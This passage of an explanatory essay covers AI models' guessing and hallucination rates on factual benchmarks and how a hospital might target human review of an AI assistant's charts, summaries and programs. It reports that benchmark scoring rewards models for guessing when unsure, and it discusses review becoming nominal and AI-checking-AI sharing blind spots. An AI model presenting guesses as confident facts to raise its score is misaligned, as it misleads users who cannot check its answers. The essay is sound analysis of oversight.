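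The rate varies widely among other leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low guessing rate doesn't make a model the best choice for every purpose. The same page gives net scores (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) of 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Combined with the guessing rates, these imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong, which is almost four times as many wrong answers. Someone who checks every answer anyway might still prefer Opus, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check.

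A model can also reach a guessing rate of zero by refusing every question. Its net score would then be 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. That is now far below the leading models, which score around 50.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both answered 38.8% of questions correctly. But Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. By Artificial Analysis' definition, their guessing rates would be 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. Some other models declined about half of all questions, which makes them less useful unless they would have answered most of those questions incorrectly.

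Readers need to check how hallucination rates are defined before comparing them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for the same model on its own test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 51% also can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because Artificial Analysis updated the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

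Training and testing probably explain much of the guessing. Most benchmarks give no marks for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only raise the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames this for the persistence of made-up facts, though it notes that attempts which may fail are useful in programming, where someone can run the code to check it. The net score reduces the incentive to guess by subtracting a point for each error. But by the rule above, a model trained to maximise the net score should still guess whenever it is more than 50% sure, while a hospital may need it to be at least 83% sure.

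### Where review finds the most errors

In a hundred jobs of each kind, the hospital can expect 53 errors, 40 of them in charts. Suppose reviewers have time to check 100 jobs and catch 80% of the errors in those they check. If they pick jobs at random, they check a third of the jobs and find about 53 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 14 errors. If they check only the charts, they find 40 × 0.8 = 32.

Using the assistant's confidence to choose which outputs to check improves on this. With the figures in the table above, 36 of the 40 misread charts are among the 60 that the assistant is less than 90% sure about. Checking only those 60 finds 29 errors, nearly as many as checking all 100, and leaves time for 40 other jobs.

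So far every error has counted the same. The value of a check is the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times what the error would cost. Since charts go wrong about 13 times as often as programs, checking a program is worth more only if a faulty program does more than 13 times as much damage as a misread chart. This is quite possible, because a misread chart affects one patient's entry in a study, but a faulty program can spoil the whole analysis. Suppose the costs are as follows:

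| Job | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Value of one check | Value of 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 40% | $100 | $32 | $3,200 |
| Summary | 10% | $300 | $24 | $2,400 |
| Program | 3% | $2,000 | $48 | $4,800 |
| Random mix | 17.7% | | $34.67 | $3,467 |

With these costs, reviewers should check the programs, even though they would find only two or three errors. Checking all the charts would be worse than picking jobs at random. But checking time can reverse the order again. If a program takes an hour to check and a chart takes five minutes, an hour of checking is worth $48 for programs and $384 for charts.

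The hospital should also keep checking some outputs at random. If reviewers look only at charts, they won't notice when a new version of the assistant gets worse at programming. The random checks would need to include a fair number of programs. Even if a perfect reviewer checked 100 programs and found no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, because an assistant with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing 100 good programs in a row.

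### People as reviewers

The 80% in these calculations is a guess, and people may do much worse when an AI system's output looks convincing. The best-known evidence is the 2023 experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 management consultants work on realistic business tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks within the model's ability, the consultants using GPT-4 got more done, worked faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, they gave the correct answer 19 percentage points less often than those working without it.

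These were skilled people, and the other group's results suggest they could have done the task better without help. Accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgement would have been better is called over-reliance. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment doesn't show where the frontier lies now. It is still relevant to a hospital whose staff can't tell where the frontier lies for their own assistant.

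More recent experiments give little reason to think people have become good at this. The judges in *Confirmation bias* were hard to help, and those in Carro and colleagues' experiment became no more accurate after reading a single model's case for one answer. However, Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know much about, and a hospital's specialists may do better in their own field.

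Reviewers can also err in the other direction and "correct" outputs that were right. If the assistant's accuracy is $a$, and reviewers put right a share $c$ of its errors but spoil a share $f$ of its correct outputs, the accuracy after review is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

With $c$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, review helps with charts and summaries but makes the programs worse:

| Job | Before review | After review | Review helps only if reviewers spoil fewer than |
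|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 60% | 89% | 53% of correct outputs |
| Summaries | 90% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Programs | 97% | 94.6% | 2.5% |

As the assistant improves, reviewers must raise fewer false alarms to remain useful, so a reviewer who helped last year can do harm this year without having changed. For programs, an easy remedy is to run a test before changing anything. For summaries, a second specialist could settle the disagreement between the assistant and the first reviewer.

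Dividing the work between a person and an AI assistant may be better than having people review everything the assistant produces. Suppose a clerk working alone reads 95% of charts correctly. If the assistant passes the 60 doubtful charts to the clerk and keeps the other 40, the clerk gets 57 right and the assistant 36, for a total of 93 out of 100, compared with 89 when reviewers look over all the assistant's readings. The clerk also never sees the assistant's guesses and so can't be misled by them. But the clerk alone would have got 95 right, so dividing the work saves the clerk 40% of the reading but doesn't improve accuracy. The result also depends on how well the assistant's confidence is calibrated. If it were equally confident about every chart, it would have to choose 60 at random, and the total would fall to 81.

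### Knowing where the weak spots are

The Straits Times column discusses two economists' papers on AI whose quality users can't easily see. In the first, Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares using AI to crossing a river on planks laid between pylons. The pylons are tasks that the model has learned, and in between it has to interpolate. If a task lies at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the nearest pylons, the expected squared error is

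$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d_1 d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

The error is zero at a pylon and largest in the middle of a plank. It is 2 in the middle of an 8-metre plank and 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre plank.

Suppose the planks alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Their average length is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the plank underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can accept an average of at most 6 metres would wrongly think the bridge safe if they relied on the 5-metre average. Gans concludes that benchmark averages can understate the risk users face. This holds for a benchmark that counts every gap in a model's knowledge once. A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as users bring them would give the right average, but users still couldn't learn from it which planks to avoid.

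A user who knows where the long planks are can use the AI on the short ones and handle the other tasks another way. This makes the AI useful even when a user without this knowledge would be right to refuse it. Doubling the number of pylons reduces the average length of the plank underfoot to 3.4 metres, so the user with the 6-metre limit no longer needs to know where the long planks are, but a hospital with a 3-metre limit still does. As models improve, knowing their weak spots therefore loses value for casual uses well before it does for dangerous ones.

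Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where AI is reliable when tasks vary in many ways, because they learn little about one task from doing another. He told The Straits Times, "the difficulty is that with AI, we don't know which is which".

### Whether review can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor expect directing and checking AI to become much of what people do at work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, similarly expect people to set the aims, check the results and take responsibility for them, but they think this arrangement is unstable. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They point out that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, made things people could check in seconds. Longer and more serious jobs can't be checked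 so quickly. They use the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

A company may have good financial reasons to enter that zone. In the hospital's example, checking a chart prevents an average loss of $32. If the check costs $20 of staff time, it is worth doing. But if half of the loss falls on patients or on other researchers, the hospital saves only $16 by checking and is better off skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make whoever uses unverified AI bear the full cost of its errors.

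Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, which AI is taking over. If junior clerks at the hospital no longer read charts, in ten years there may be nobody who can tell whether the assistant has read one correctly. They warn that having AI check AI instead creates false confidence when the two systems share blind spots, and the evidence on correlated errors supports this.

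Review can become nominal simply because there is too much output to check. If the assistant's output grows tenfold to 3,000 jobs a week and its error rates all halve, it makes 265 errors instead of 53. The same 100 checks, all of charts, now find 16 of them, so the number of uncaught errors rises from 21 to 249. Requiring a person to approve every output wouldn't help much, since one full-time reviewer would have 48 seconds for each.

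This is a serious problem for the more comfortable version of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, in which people's jobs change but they keep real control. Yet checking doesn't always depend on how much time people have. Computers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and people had to examine only the statement of the theorem. Where such checks exist, or engineers can build them, output can grow without overwhelming the reviewers.

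Chart readings have no such check, but staff can still review a random sample when there are too many readings to check individually. A sample of 100 charts measures the error rate about as well for 10,000 charts as for 1,000. Staff can use it to decide whether the assistant is good enough to keep, or which kinds of chart to stop giving it, without correcting each reading. This may be all the control the hospital needs for a research database where some errors are acceptable. It isn't enough for decisions such as a patient's dose, where a single error can kill. For those, the hospital would have to limit the assistant's output to what its staff have time to check properly.
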